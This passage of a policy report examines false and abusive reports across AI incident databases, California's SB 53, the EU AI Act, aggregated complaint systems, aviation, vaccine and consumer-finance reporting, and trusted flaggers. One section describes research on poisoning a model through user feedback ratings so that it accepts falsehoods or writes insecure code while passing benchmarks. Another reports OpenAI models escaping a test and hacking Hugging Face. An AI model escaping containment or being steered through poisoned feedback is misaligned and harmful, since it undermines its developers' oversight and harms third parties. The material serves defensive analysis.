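FLARE-AI's design could also limit the damage, because it passes status updates from a recipient to other coordinators. An organisation that found a report to be fabricated could therefore tell the rest. Recipients would need to see the evidence as well as the verdict. Otherwise, a developer that wrongly dismissed a report about its own product could lead everyone else to dismiss it too.

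A stronger control would send reports from unknown senders to one reviewer first and release them to the others after a basic check. In the example, the flood would again take up 83 hours. But honest newcomers would wait longer, so urgent dangers would need a faster route, and attackers would describe their reports as urgent to use it.

### What incident databases count

Journalists, researchers and lawmakers use public databases to judge which AI systems cause harm, so a false entry could damage a company's reputation for years. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts submissions from the public and covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Human editors decide whether a submission describes a new incident or adds another article to an existing one. Because the harm need only be alleged, an entry means that somebody has made a credible-looking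 claim, which the editors may not have checked against the system's logs.

The database mainly collects events that have appeared in the news, so its editors can check submissions against published coverage. It also publishes a leaderboard of contributors to encourage more submissions. Like Google's public totals of copyright requests, a leaderboard based on volume rewards people for sending more, whether or not the submissions are useful.

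The OECD's monitor uses machine learning to find and classify reports of AI incidents in news media that the OECD considers reputable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of a system that reaches a broad audience. An attacker can't fill its records just by submitting a form many times and would have to get a story published, which used to be a serious obstacle.

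Coverage by an established news site is a weaker safeguard against false reports now that companies such as Clickout Media buy up such sites. Somebody who controlled ten of them could publish ten versions of an invented chatbot failure. An incident database would then list one false incident with ten apparent confirmations, or ten false incidents if it didn't recognise that the articles described the same event. Two articles should count as independent confirmation only if they come from sites with different owners and each has its own evidence, such as separate interviews, court papers or logs.

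Even honest news coverage also distorts the counts. A famous company's chatbot will make the news for a mistake that nobody would report if a small company's chatbot made it. Sidhu and colleagues add that researchers haven't agreed on how to count recurring failures. If one model gives the same wrong dose to 1,000 people, a database could record one incident or 1,000. Either method is valid, but using one for OpenAI and the other for Google would make their counts impossible to compare. Dai and colleagues conclude that these databases can provide only approximate frequencies of news events, not detailed information about how a particular system behaves.

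Differences in scope make comparisons harder still, as these definitions, drawn mostly from Sidhu and colleagues, show.

| Record or law | What counts as an incident | Harm that has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment | Included if it was a near miss |
| OECD | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Left out of the definition of an incident |
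| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm, serious disruption of infrastructure or breach of fundamental-rights law | Left out |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, or death or injury from stolen or altered models or loss of control | Included if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |

### Who may report to governments

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, lets developers and members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

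Anyone can report an event confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Few outsiders could know that last detail, and the law doesn't require them to supply logs or other proof.

The office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. This protects the review of developer reports, the most important part of the system, from a flood of public ones, because the office can set aside 10,000 public reports and still do what the law requires. But it leaves genuine public reports unprotected. These matter most when a developer has hidden an incident, and that developer would benefit if junk reports led the office to stop reading the public queue.

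Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks this rule or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The law contains no equivalent penalty for a member of the public who sends a false report. It also gives the accused developer no right to see the report or respond to it.

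Confidentiality partly makes up for this. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a rival can't file a false one and then have a journalist obtain it as an official document. The rival could still tell journalists that it had reported the company to the state. The exemption also prevents outside researchers from auditing the reports the way they have audited copyright notices.

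Employees have a separate reporting route. The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation. Reasonable cause is a better test than the honest belief that protects senders of copyright notices, because it covers an engineer who misreads good evidence but not someone who makes an accusation without evidence.

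From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals. No official figures are due before then. The first totals will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so they may reveal little about how many reports the public sent or how many were false. Publishing the number of unreviewed reports would take almost no effort and would show whether the public route was working.

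SB 53's narrow definition has already excluded a serious case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the hack, an omission that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls a mistake. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it.

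Before the law passed, Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it after regular reviews, because noise had obscured useful information in other reporting systems. They also recommended requiring reports from developers and accepting voluntary ones from users. The hack is consistent with that advice but suggests that reviews need to happen quickly. A narrow definition can still cover a model that breaks into another company's computers, since such events are rare enough for the office to read every report about them.

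New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting laws on advanced AI that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report. An earlier version tied incidents to very large harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. The final version adopts California's definition, Sidhu and colleagues note, so it also has the gap that the hack exposed.

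Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Members of the public don't file these reports, but they can complain to a national authority if they think somebody has broken the Act. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that determine which systems Article 73 covers.

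Compulsory reporting by companies is hard for outsiders to weaponize, because they would have to impersonate a company to file in its name. Companies could misuse it more subtly. A developer that is penalized for failing to report but not for over-reporting may report every trivial fault, and a regulator with few staff could then miss a serious one. A company could also blame an accident on a supplier's model before anyone knows the cause. The European Commission's template sensibly asks for a likely cause first and the definitive cause in a final report.

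### Acting on patterns

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people describe their experiences with one AI system and the reporting system's operator looks for patterns as reports accumulate. A strong enough pattern triggers action, so the operator doesn't need to decide whether each report is true. One report of a bad answer might describe a fluke or be fabricated, but hundreds of similar complaints after an update suggest a fault in the update. The approach is modeled on vaccine monitoring, which looks for side effects that appear unusually often.

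OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT without recognising the problem, then withdrew it about a week later, after complaints spread on social media. Dai and colleagues point out that relying on social media in this way favours faults that are funny or shocking. If a chatbot gave slightly worse medical advice to speakers of one language, the fault would be less likely to go viral, but a proper reporting system might reveal the pattern.

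What a reporting channel can do depends on who runs it. A developer can check reports against its own records and change the model, but it can also ignore or conceal what it finds. An outside group can publish its findings but has little to work with beyond the reports. A hospital that uses an AI system to write up medical appointments falls in between. It knows which clinicians sent the reports and can compare the AI's notes with their corrections, so it would be difficult to flood the channel with invented complaints. Dai and colleagues studied such a system and found types of error that could affect patients' safety.

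The hardest assumption to justify is that different groups report harm at the same rate. Suppose a bank's loan algorithm wrongly rejects 200 people in each of two equally large groups. If 10% of those affected in the first group complain and 30% in the second, the operator receives 20 reports from one group and 60 from the other. The algorithm appears three times as harmful to the second group, although it treats both alike. If it wrongly rejected 600 people in the first group instead, the operator would receive 60 reports from each group and see no difference.

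In earlier work, Dai and colleagues built an assumed limit on how much reporting rates could vary into their statistical test. The test works if the limit is right. If the operator assumed that one group might report up to twice as often as another, the threefold gap in the first example would still look like discrimination. Surveying a random sample of applicants, including people who never complained, would give a better estimate of the reporting rates but would take time and money.

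The test limits how often chance alone sets off an alarm, but it doesn't protect against deliberate false reports. Somebody could invent 40 complaints from the quieter group and turn 20 reports into 60. Dai and colleagues accept that people may try to game such a system and compare the danger to review bombing, in which a crowd posts hostile reviews of a product. One convincing false report has little effect when reports are aggregated, but language models and fake accounts make it easy to submit 40 of them.

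Verifying a subset of reports, one of the options they list, would help a great deal. If 40 of the 60 reports were fake, a random check of 15 would find ten fakes on average. The operator would need private records from only 15 people to learn that it couldn't trust the pattern. It should choose the reports at random, because if it checks only the most detailed ones, an attacker can prepare a few excellent fakes.

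Dai and colleagues suggest that showing the public which complaints are increasing might encourage others with the same problem to come forward. An attacker could also use this information to work out how many more reports were needed to trigger a response. Delaying publication would reduce that advantage. The first response to a pattern of complaints should usually be an investigation. If a known number of complaints automatically led to withdrawal, a rival could force a good product off the market by filing that many.

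Dai and colleagues know of no AI system for which this kind of reporting is in mainstream use, so these are predictions about a design that few people have tried. This kind of reporting also can't replace individual review. If someone uses an AI tool to turn a woman's photograph into a nude, she needs somebody to act on her report, even if few other people have complained.

### When ratings train the model

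*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and found that feedback of the kind one ordinary user could give was enough to alter a model. The altered models became more likely to accept false statements as true or to write insecure code. Developers have generally regarded such training as low-risk, assuming that millions of honest ratings would drown out a few malicious ones.

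Adding much more honest feedback did not eliminate the effect. An operator that measures only the percentage of suspicious ratings could therefore be falsely reassured, because even a small percentage of a very large collection may include enough of them to do harm. The altered models also scored about the same as before on a standard test of general knowledge, so a developer relying on that test would not have noticed a problem.

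The experiment attacked small, openly available models rather than a live product, and commercial developers may filter feedback in ways that would have stopped the attack. Models that chose a false statement from a list often didn't repeat it when they answered in their own words, although insecure code appeared in both kinds of test. The result shows a weakness in the training method, but it doesn't show that a stranger can easily change ChatGPT's answers.

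Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences, but they recommend auditing feedback and being careful with unfiltered ratings. Given their results, a developer could limit how much any one person contributes to training and examine groups of ratings that all favour the same unusual claim. It could also compare a new version's answers on sensitive subjects with the old version's before release. It should record which ratings went into each version so that it can remove bad ones and retrain the model.

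Strict limits on new accounts would stop some attackers but also silence people who submit only one rating, to flag a dangerous answer. To avoid this, the developer could have a person review an answer after a single thumbs-down from a new account, even if that rating is never used to train a model.

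## Records of aviation, vaccine and consumer complaint systems

Most reporting channels for AI are too new to show how their rules affect honest people over many years. US agencies have run comparable channels under very different rules for aviation since 1976, for vaccines since 1990 and for consumer finance since 2011. Pilots who report a mistake get some protection from punishment. Anyone can report a reaction to a vaccine, and the government publishes the report without verifying it. A complaint about a bank or lender goes to that company, which has to reply.

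### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

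The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA asked NASA to collect the reports because it "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community" from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

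Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Analysts read the reports, sometimes call the sender, and then remove the names of people and companies. The analysts have more than 175,000 hours of flying experience between them, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA says it has never revealed a sender's identity in more than 1.4 million reports.

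Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will waive the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The waiver covers only inadvertent mistakes and excludes accidents, crimes and cases that show a pilot is not competent to fly. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached.

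A liar has little to gain from this system. If a pilot invented a story about a rival airline, NASA would delete the airline's name, and the report would not ground any planes. B is therefore close to zero in the sender's inequality, and the system hardly needs a penalty. An invented hazard could still waste an analyst's time.

The waiver encourages self-serving reports. A pilot who deliberately ignored an altitude limit might describe it as a slip, and AOPA acknowledges that pilots sometimes file to gain immunity. Pilots also have more reason to report a mistake if they think a controller noticed it. Reports of altitude errors could therefore rise because pilots made more errors, or only because more pilots feared that somebody had seen them. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference article, warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid sample.

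Even when reports are honest, there can be too many for staff to handle. By 2017, NASA's aviation reporting system was receiving about 378 reports every working day. By NASA's totals, it had issued one safety alert for roughly every 234 reports since it began. In an older article by InvestigateWest, a news organisation, the system's director said about ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. The system's funding had been flat since 1997.

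### A public list of suspected vaccine reactions

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from anyone, including patients, parents and lawyers. Doctors and manufacturers must report certain events. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run the system and publish the entries without patients' names. An entry means only that somebody reported a health problem after a vaccination. Knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime punishable by a fine or prison.

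That threat did not stop James Laidler, an anaesthetist who wanted to expose the system's weakness. In the early 2000s, he reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the report went into the database. A staff member later called him and deleted it, but only after he agreed.

VAERS can tolerate some nonsense because officials look for patterns before they act. One method compares how often a symptom appears in reports about one vaccine with how often it appears in reports about others. If a of the n reports about a new vaccine mention the symptom, and c of the m reports about other vaccines do, then

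proportional reporting ratio = (a/n) / (c/m)

Suppose 40 of 2,000 reports about a new vaccine mention heart inflammation, compared with 100 of 50,000 reports about other vaccines. The shares are 2% and 0.2%, so the ratio is 10, which would justify an investigation. If publicity doubled every kind of report about the new vaccine, the ratio would stay at 10. But a campaign that filed 40 false reports of heart inflammation would raise it to nearly 20, and one that filed 2,000 false reports of headaches would cut it to 5.

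Officials also compare the number of reports with the number of cases they would expect without the vaccine. This comparison helped to confirm that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Reports from Israel and the US military had raised the suspicion in early 2021. CDC researchers then checked the medical details of 1,991 VAERS reports of myocarditis and found that 1,626 met their definition. Boys aged 16 and 17 had about 106 cases per million doses in the week after their second dose of Pfizer's vaccine, compared with the one or two expected at normal rates. The FDA added a warning to the vaccines in June 2021.

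Each part of that comparison depended on information from outside the reports. Officials knew roughly how many doses clinics had given and how common myocarditis normally is, and doctors could confirm a case with blood tests and scans. The AI reporting that Dai and colleagues propose could lack such information. An outside group collecting complaints about a chatbot would seldom know how many people had asked it about medicine, so it could compare numbers of complaints but not calculate the rate of harm.

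Raw counts of reports can mislead when quoted without the number of events expected anyway. In May 2021, the television host Tucker Carlson used data from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to tell viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. More than 100 million Americans had received at least one dose by then. Just under 1% of the US population dies in an ordinary year, so about 17,000 people in a group of 100 million would die in any given week without a vaccine. Clinics also had to report deaths after COVID-19 vaccination whatever the cause. Carlson's implication that the vaccines had caused these deaths would have been wrong even if every report was truthful, so penalties for false reports would not have prevented this misuse.

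Officials have drawn disputed conclusions from the database too. In November 2025, Vinay Prasad, who then headed the FDA's vaccine division, told staff in a memo that at least ten children had died because of COVID-19 vaccination. He based this on a review of 96 deaths reported to VAERS. Reviewing individual cases is a much better method than counting entries, but the memo left out the details outside doctors needed to check the ten cases.

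### Complaints that companies must answer

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards most complaints to the company concerned within a day. The company normally has 15 days to respond, or 60 in harder cases. It can give the customer money, correct a record, explain why it will do neither, or return the complaint for a reason such as suspected fraud. The CFPB does not check whether each complaint is true.

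Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rose from 352,400 in 2019 to 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. Most of those complaints concerned Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three large bureaus that keep records of people's debts.

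Dishonest senders can profit from these complaints in a way they can't from aviation reports. A person who really owes a debt may get a better loan if a bureau deletes the record of it, and credit-repair firms charge customers for trying to get such records deleted. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, describes form complaints encouraged by these firms and by social media, and complaints from people who were never customers of the company they complained about. The three bureaus reported making corrections or giving other non-monetary relief in 2.1 million cases in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Some of those complaints were probably about real errors, but others may have succeeded because deleting an entry was easier than investigating it.

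Nobody has a reliable count of the false complaints. The CFPB blames credit-repair firms, online influencers and AI tools that let "bad actors" flood the system, but does not estimate how much each contributed. In 2025, companies returned 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud, about 8% of those they received, and another 63,200 because an unauthorized third party seemed to be involved. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of the fraud returns. Without that bureau's fraud returns, returns for either reason would have come to about 2% of complaints. The bureau was either much better than its competitors at spotting fraud or much quicker to allege it.

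The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received one complaint for every 21 residents of Georgia and one for every 460 residents of Vermont. Errors in credit records are unlikely to be 22 times as common in Georgia as in Vermont. But the gap could partly reflect differences in financial hardship and word of mouth, and one person can complain about four companies in a single session.

Genuine errors are common enough to produce millions of complaints. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, cites a 2012 government study in which one in five consumers had a verified error in a credit report. That would be over 40 million people, so even a small rise in the share who complain could greatly increase the number of complaints.

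### Templates and AI-written complaints

Identical wording is weaker evidence of fraud than it seems. The Frank on Fraud blog post *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* counts 5,097 people in 32 states who used the same account of having their identity stolen "like a thief in the night", and estimates that 43% of all the complaint narratives the CFPB has published came from templates. Few victims would independently choose those words, but some may have copied them because they did not know how to describe what had happened. Credit bureaus use templates as well. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found nearly identical replies from them, each used more than 1,000 times.

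AI writing is an even weaker sign of whether a complaint is honest. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 687,241 consumer complaints and estimated that AI had helped write 17.7% of the text by August 2024. The share was 19.9% in areas where fewer people had degrees, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. A filter that rejected AI-written complaints would therefore turn away many people who find formal writing difficult.

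The timing also suggests that AI did not cause most of the growth in 2024. The estimated share of AI-assisted text rose only from 15.3% to 17.7% between August 2023 and August 2024, while the annual number of complaints nearly doubled, so complaints written without detectable AI help must have increased almost as fast. But text from newer models may be harder to detect, and these figures end before 2025, when complaints doubled again.

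AI may still help complainants who use it. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports that Shin and Kim examined more than 820,000 CFPB complaints and found that companies were more likely to grant relief when AI had helped with the writing. The people who used AI may also have been more persistent or had better cases. If the writing made the difference, companies were rewarding style, which would help honest people with weak English but also dishonest people with no case. Shin and Kim estimated that AI assisted only about 5% of complaints, but such estimates depend heavily on the method.

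### New filters and who they stop

In February 2026, the CFPB began warning people not to complain about an error in their credit record unless they had already disputed it with the credit bureau and had either received an answer or waited 45 days. They must attest that they have done so. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports that the agency announced further changes in June. People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile number, and anyone helping them must disclose that they are doing so. The CFPB also plans to check postal addresses.

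Requiring people to dispute an error with the credit bureau first is reasonable in principle, since the bureau can correct its own records. The weakness is in enforcement, because the CFPB stops processing a complaint if the company says the customer never disputed the error. Since 2020, about 90% of complainants have said they did. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed it as often as customers claimed it. At these rates, roughly 530 of every 1,000 people who complain about Equifax could have their complaints dropped on Equifax's word, despite saying they disputed the error first. Some of these people may be lying, but the gap between the bureaus suggests that the bureaus' records or definitions differ.

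The CFPB once used a similar filter, according to the National Consumer Law Center. It forwarded credit reporting complaints only if people could give the tracking number of an earlier dispute, but dropped the requirement because it was too strict. The centre also argues that the law does not require people to go to the credit bureau first, and that the dispute procedure makes little sense for the 30% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 that concerned improper use of a report. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help*, the new notices appear even before people file complaints about mortgages and debt collection.

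The credit bureaus' trade association had also asked for limits on complaints from a single phone number or internet address. In *Consumer Response Intake Form and Process* (2026), more than 50 consumer and civil rights groups object that such limits would shut out people who complain from a public library or with help from a legal aid office. A credit-repair firm could get around the limits by buying more phone numbers, so they might block library users more reliably than the firm.

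These changes came as the agency was trying to shrink. It called the system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims" and proposed having 40% fewer staff work on consumer complaints than at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). If complaints fall, the total alone will not show whether the filters stopped fraud or discouraged people with real problems.

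In August 2026, the CFPB also stopped publishing the text of people's complaints, which it had published with their consent for over a decade. The CFPB argued that unverified, one-sided stories mislead consumers and needlessly harm companies' reputations. That concern is fair when a rival or disgruntled customer wants to embarrass a company. But someone who complains to get a debt deleted doesn't need the complaint to be published, so ending publication will do little to stop credit-repair abuse.

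Ending publication will also make abuse harder for outsiders to find, because the blogger who counted the templates and the researchers who measured AI use all worked from published complaints. Journalists investigating the companies used them too. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, Jacobs (2026) describes using the narratives repeatedly in reporting for ProPublica. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, one campaigner argues that companies fix problems because complaints are public.

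### Which comparisons with AI hold

| | Aviation | Vaccines | Consumer finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a report triggers | Analysis and sometimes an alert | A database entry, and an investigation if a pattern appears | A reply from the company, and often a correction |
| Who sees it | NASA, then the public with names removed | Officials, and the public without patients' names | The CFPB and the company |
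| Whether the sender is known | To NASA, until it removes the name | To officials, if the sender gives a name | To the CFPB and the company |
| What a lie can cost | Little, but deliberate violations get no waiver | A fine or prison | A threat of civil and criminal penalties |

The amount of abuse seems to depend more on what a false report can gain (first row) than on the penalty for making one (last row). Consumer complaints have the most obvious problem with false reports, even though the CFPB threatens penalties, because a successful complaint can be worth thousands of dollars in cheaper credit. A false aviation report gains the reporter almost nothing. The comparison covers only three systems with very different users, but it is consistent with copyright law, where an oath has not stopped people from lying to get articles removed.

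A flaw report that leads only to an investigation resembles an aviation report, so a developer can accept it with few conditions. Public complaints about a chatbot's answers are closer to VAERS reports, if someone can count conversations and verify a sample. A demand to remove an image most resembles a consumer complaint, because the sender gets something specific from the operator. That comparison is still loose, because a credit bureau can restore a deleted debt the next month with little harm, while the harm from suppressing a news story or delaying the removal of an intimate image is harder to undo.

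### Whether punishing bad reports silences good ones

Safety specialists argue that people stop reporting when they fear punishment, and that an organisation then learns about a danger only after an accident. Denmark's experience supports this. After a 2001 law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment, reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980. The controllers had evidently known about many more problems than they had reported. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection may not explain the whole increase.

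Controllers and pilots are a small, trained group who could lose their licences. NASA knows who they are when a report arrives, and they mostly describe their own mistakes. By contrast, a stranger who accuses somebody else under an invented name isn't confessing anything, so a promise not to punish that person would only remove one of the few risks of lying.

Companies that act on mere suspicion of bad reports can also turn away truthful ones. In 2021, all three credit bureaus mostly returned complaints without addressing them. The following January, the CFPB criticised them for using "speculative criteria" to decide that third parties had sent the complaints, which left people without help. The bureaus changed course later that year. Even without a fine, a person whose truthful complaint goes unanswered has little reason to send another.

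AI developers' staff are the closest equivalent to pilots. Like the United crew in 1974, an engineer who accidentally switches off a safety filter, notices an hour later and switches it back on knows something that other companies could learn from. The FAA can promise pilots leniency because it controls their licences. No agency licenses AI engineers, who have most reason to fear losing their jobs, so a similar promise would have to bind their employers.

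## Combining safeguards in a working channel

A pilot's report to NASA leads to an analysis and sometimes an alert, so a false report does little harm. A complaint about a single page on itch.io ended with the whole site offline. The contrast suggests that the more a report can trigger by itself, the more carefully a channel should check it first.

### From logging to suspension

An operator can apply the rule by listing its possible responses to a report, from mildest to harshest, and setting a check for each.

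| Step | What the operator does | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the report and gives the sender a number | Nothing |
| Queue | Puts the report in line for a reviewer | The report points to something a reviewer can examine |
| Limit reach for a time | Hides one item, or shows it to fewer people | The item could be what the sender says it is |
| Remove | Takes the item offline | A reviewer has compared the claim with the item and the evidence |
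| Suspend an account | Takes everything from one uploader offline | Two reviewers have separately confirmed repeated or very serious violations |

An AI company can also take steps that affect every user, such as blocking a name or withdrawing a model. These should rank above suspension, and the company should not take them without an investigation, however many outside reports it receives.

The rule would have required the simple checks that could have prevented the itch.io outage and the removal of Press Gazette's investigation. It would also have barred Instagram from suspending The Dog Book merely because a rival's followers flagged it, since extra flags can move a report up the queue but cannot justify harsher action.

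But small steps can add up. If a platform closes accounts after three removals, three weak notices can get an account closed, so reviewers should recheck the earlier removals before suspending anyone. Even if reports can only join the queue, 40,000 of them will still bury the genuine ones. The rule also works only if checking can settle the question, which it often can't in disputes over consent.

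### When waiting does the damage

An intimate image can do most of its harm before a careful review ends. The operator can respond by immediately hiding that one item until a reviewer decides. This short hold is easy to undo and does much less harm to a lawful uploader than permanent removal.

Let v be the chance that the report is valid, V the harm that a day online does to the victim, and P the harm that a day offline does to a lawful uploader. A hold does less harm on average than waiting when

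vV > (1 − v)P

If leaving a non-consensual image up for a day hurts the victim 50 times as much as wrongly hiding an image for a day hurts the uploader, the operator should hide any reported image with more than about a 2% chance of being non-consensual. If wrongly hiding a news story for a day hurts the publisher ten times as much as leaving an infringing story up for a day hurts the copyright claimant, hiding the story makes sense only when the claim has at least a 91% chance of being valid. These ratios are guesses, but they show why one channel needs different rules for different complaints.

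A rival could still benefit from a day's hold, even if the reviewer always restored the item. Holds should therefore be limited to a few kinds of urgent harm and shouldn't count as violations by the uploader. Once a reviewer has restored an item, later reports about it should join the queue without hiding it again, unless they contain new evidence. If no reviewer looks in time, an intimate image should stay hidden, and anything else should reappear.

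A politician could not easily use such a hold against a news article, because the article is visibly not an intimate picture. The burden would fall mainly on adult performers, artists and sex educators, who need the quickest appeals because their lawful pictures look like what the sender describes.

In the United States, the operator's final decision will probably favour removal as well. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects platforms that remove content in good faith but not those that refuse a removal request, as the National Law Review points out.

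### What to ask of senders

Identity checks stop people from filing in someone else's name and make it harder for suspended senders to return, but they also deter victims who fear exposure. The operator can deter fewer of them by checking identity only when somebody disputes who the sender is or when the sender wants to report in bulk. A small separate team should check the documents, tell the reviewer only whether they match, and then delete them.

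Requiring specific evidence stops empty complaints and makes valid ones quicker to review. Some participants in Shim and Jhaver's experiment wanted to highlight the part of a post that broke the rules. Highlighting takes the sender seconds and shows the reviewer where to look.

A study of the messaging service Telegram offers some evidence that context helps. For *Binge, Bot, Repeat*, Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues (2026) sent 17 US production companies reports about 14,742 posts containing pirated films and television programmes. Each report named the work and included a screenshot, the links in the post and a description of the post's purpose. Fourteen companies replied. Four said the context helped them assess and prioritise reports, while three wanted only the links in future.

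The researchers then checked which reported posts Telegram had blocked over copyright, excluding channels where Telegram had already confirmed taking action. Telegram had blocked a median of 31.4% of reported posts for publishers that valued context, compared with 12.7% for those that preferred bare links.

This doesn't show that context caused more removals, as Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge. The publishers sorted themselves into the two groups, and all of them had received detailed reports before they stated a preference. A publisher with a large anti-piracy team might appreciate the extra detail and also press Telegram harder. If the groups contained only the four and three publishers described, they were also too small for an exact two-sided test to produce a p-value below 2/35, or about 0.057, even if every publisher in one group did better than every publisher in the other. The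 reported significance at 0.05 would then depend on a one-sided test or an approximation. A better test would add context to a random half of the reports sent to each publisher.

Rate limits restrain a single busy sender but, as the theory predicts, they also burden honest organisations that have a lot to report. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed staff at seven organisations that European regulators have approved to report illegal content. One platform sent an organisation a link that worked for an hour and accepted ten web addresses, so anyone who was too slow had to ask for another. Meta's form accepted 20. At ten addresses per form, reporting 1,000 fraudulent adverts would take 100 forms. An operator should set the limit for each verified sender and raise it when a sample of that sender's reports proves accurate.

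The sample matters because removal rates are a poor measure of a sender's accuracy. e-Enfance, a French association that runs a helpline for young people, reported harmful content to many platforms in 2025. TikTok removed content in response to 83% of the association's 1,021 notices, Instagram 55.5% of 326 and X 23% of 65, according to e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026). The content probably differed between platforms, but differences this large must partly reflect how each platform responded. If operators scored senders by removals, e-Enfance would be rated reliable on TikTok and unreliable on X.

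### Trusted flaggers

e-Enfance is one of Europe's trusted flaggers. Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can give this status to an organisation that is expert, accurate and independent of platforms. Platforms must then deal with its notices first, though they still decide what to remove. By 6 November 2026, there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 EU countries, including child protection hotlines, consumer groups and private anti-piracy firms, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*.

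These organisations can spare platforms a lot of sorting. Point de Contact, a French hotline, received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classed 45,086 pieces of content as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. Its overall removal rate was 97%, but the rate for non-consensual intimate images was 64%. Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025* gives a rate of 99.88% for child protection content. Platforms may have found consent harder to judge, even when the report came from an expert.

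Platforms seem to handle reports better when they give expert organisations priority. digiQ, a Slovak trusted flagger, found that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal hate speech reported through channels for these organisations. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess notices sent through its ordinary process, while TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. digiQ decided what counted as illegal, so the platforms might dispute some cases. But if the content reported through both routes was similar, the difference suggests that ordinary people with valid reports get much worse service.

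One trusted flagger's reports can also have very large effects. Between April and December 2025, Debunk.org sent Meta 1,468 reports, which led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages and about 5.9 million adverts, according to the *Debunk.org Trusted Flagger 2025 report*. Each report led to the removal of about 18 pages and 4,000 adverts on average. Most of the content involved fraud, illegal gambling or banned medical products, so the removals may have been fully justified. But under the rule behind the ladder, reports with such large effects need more checking. Trusted status should move a report to the front of the queue without lowering the standard of proof.

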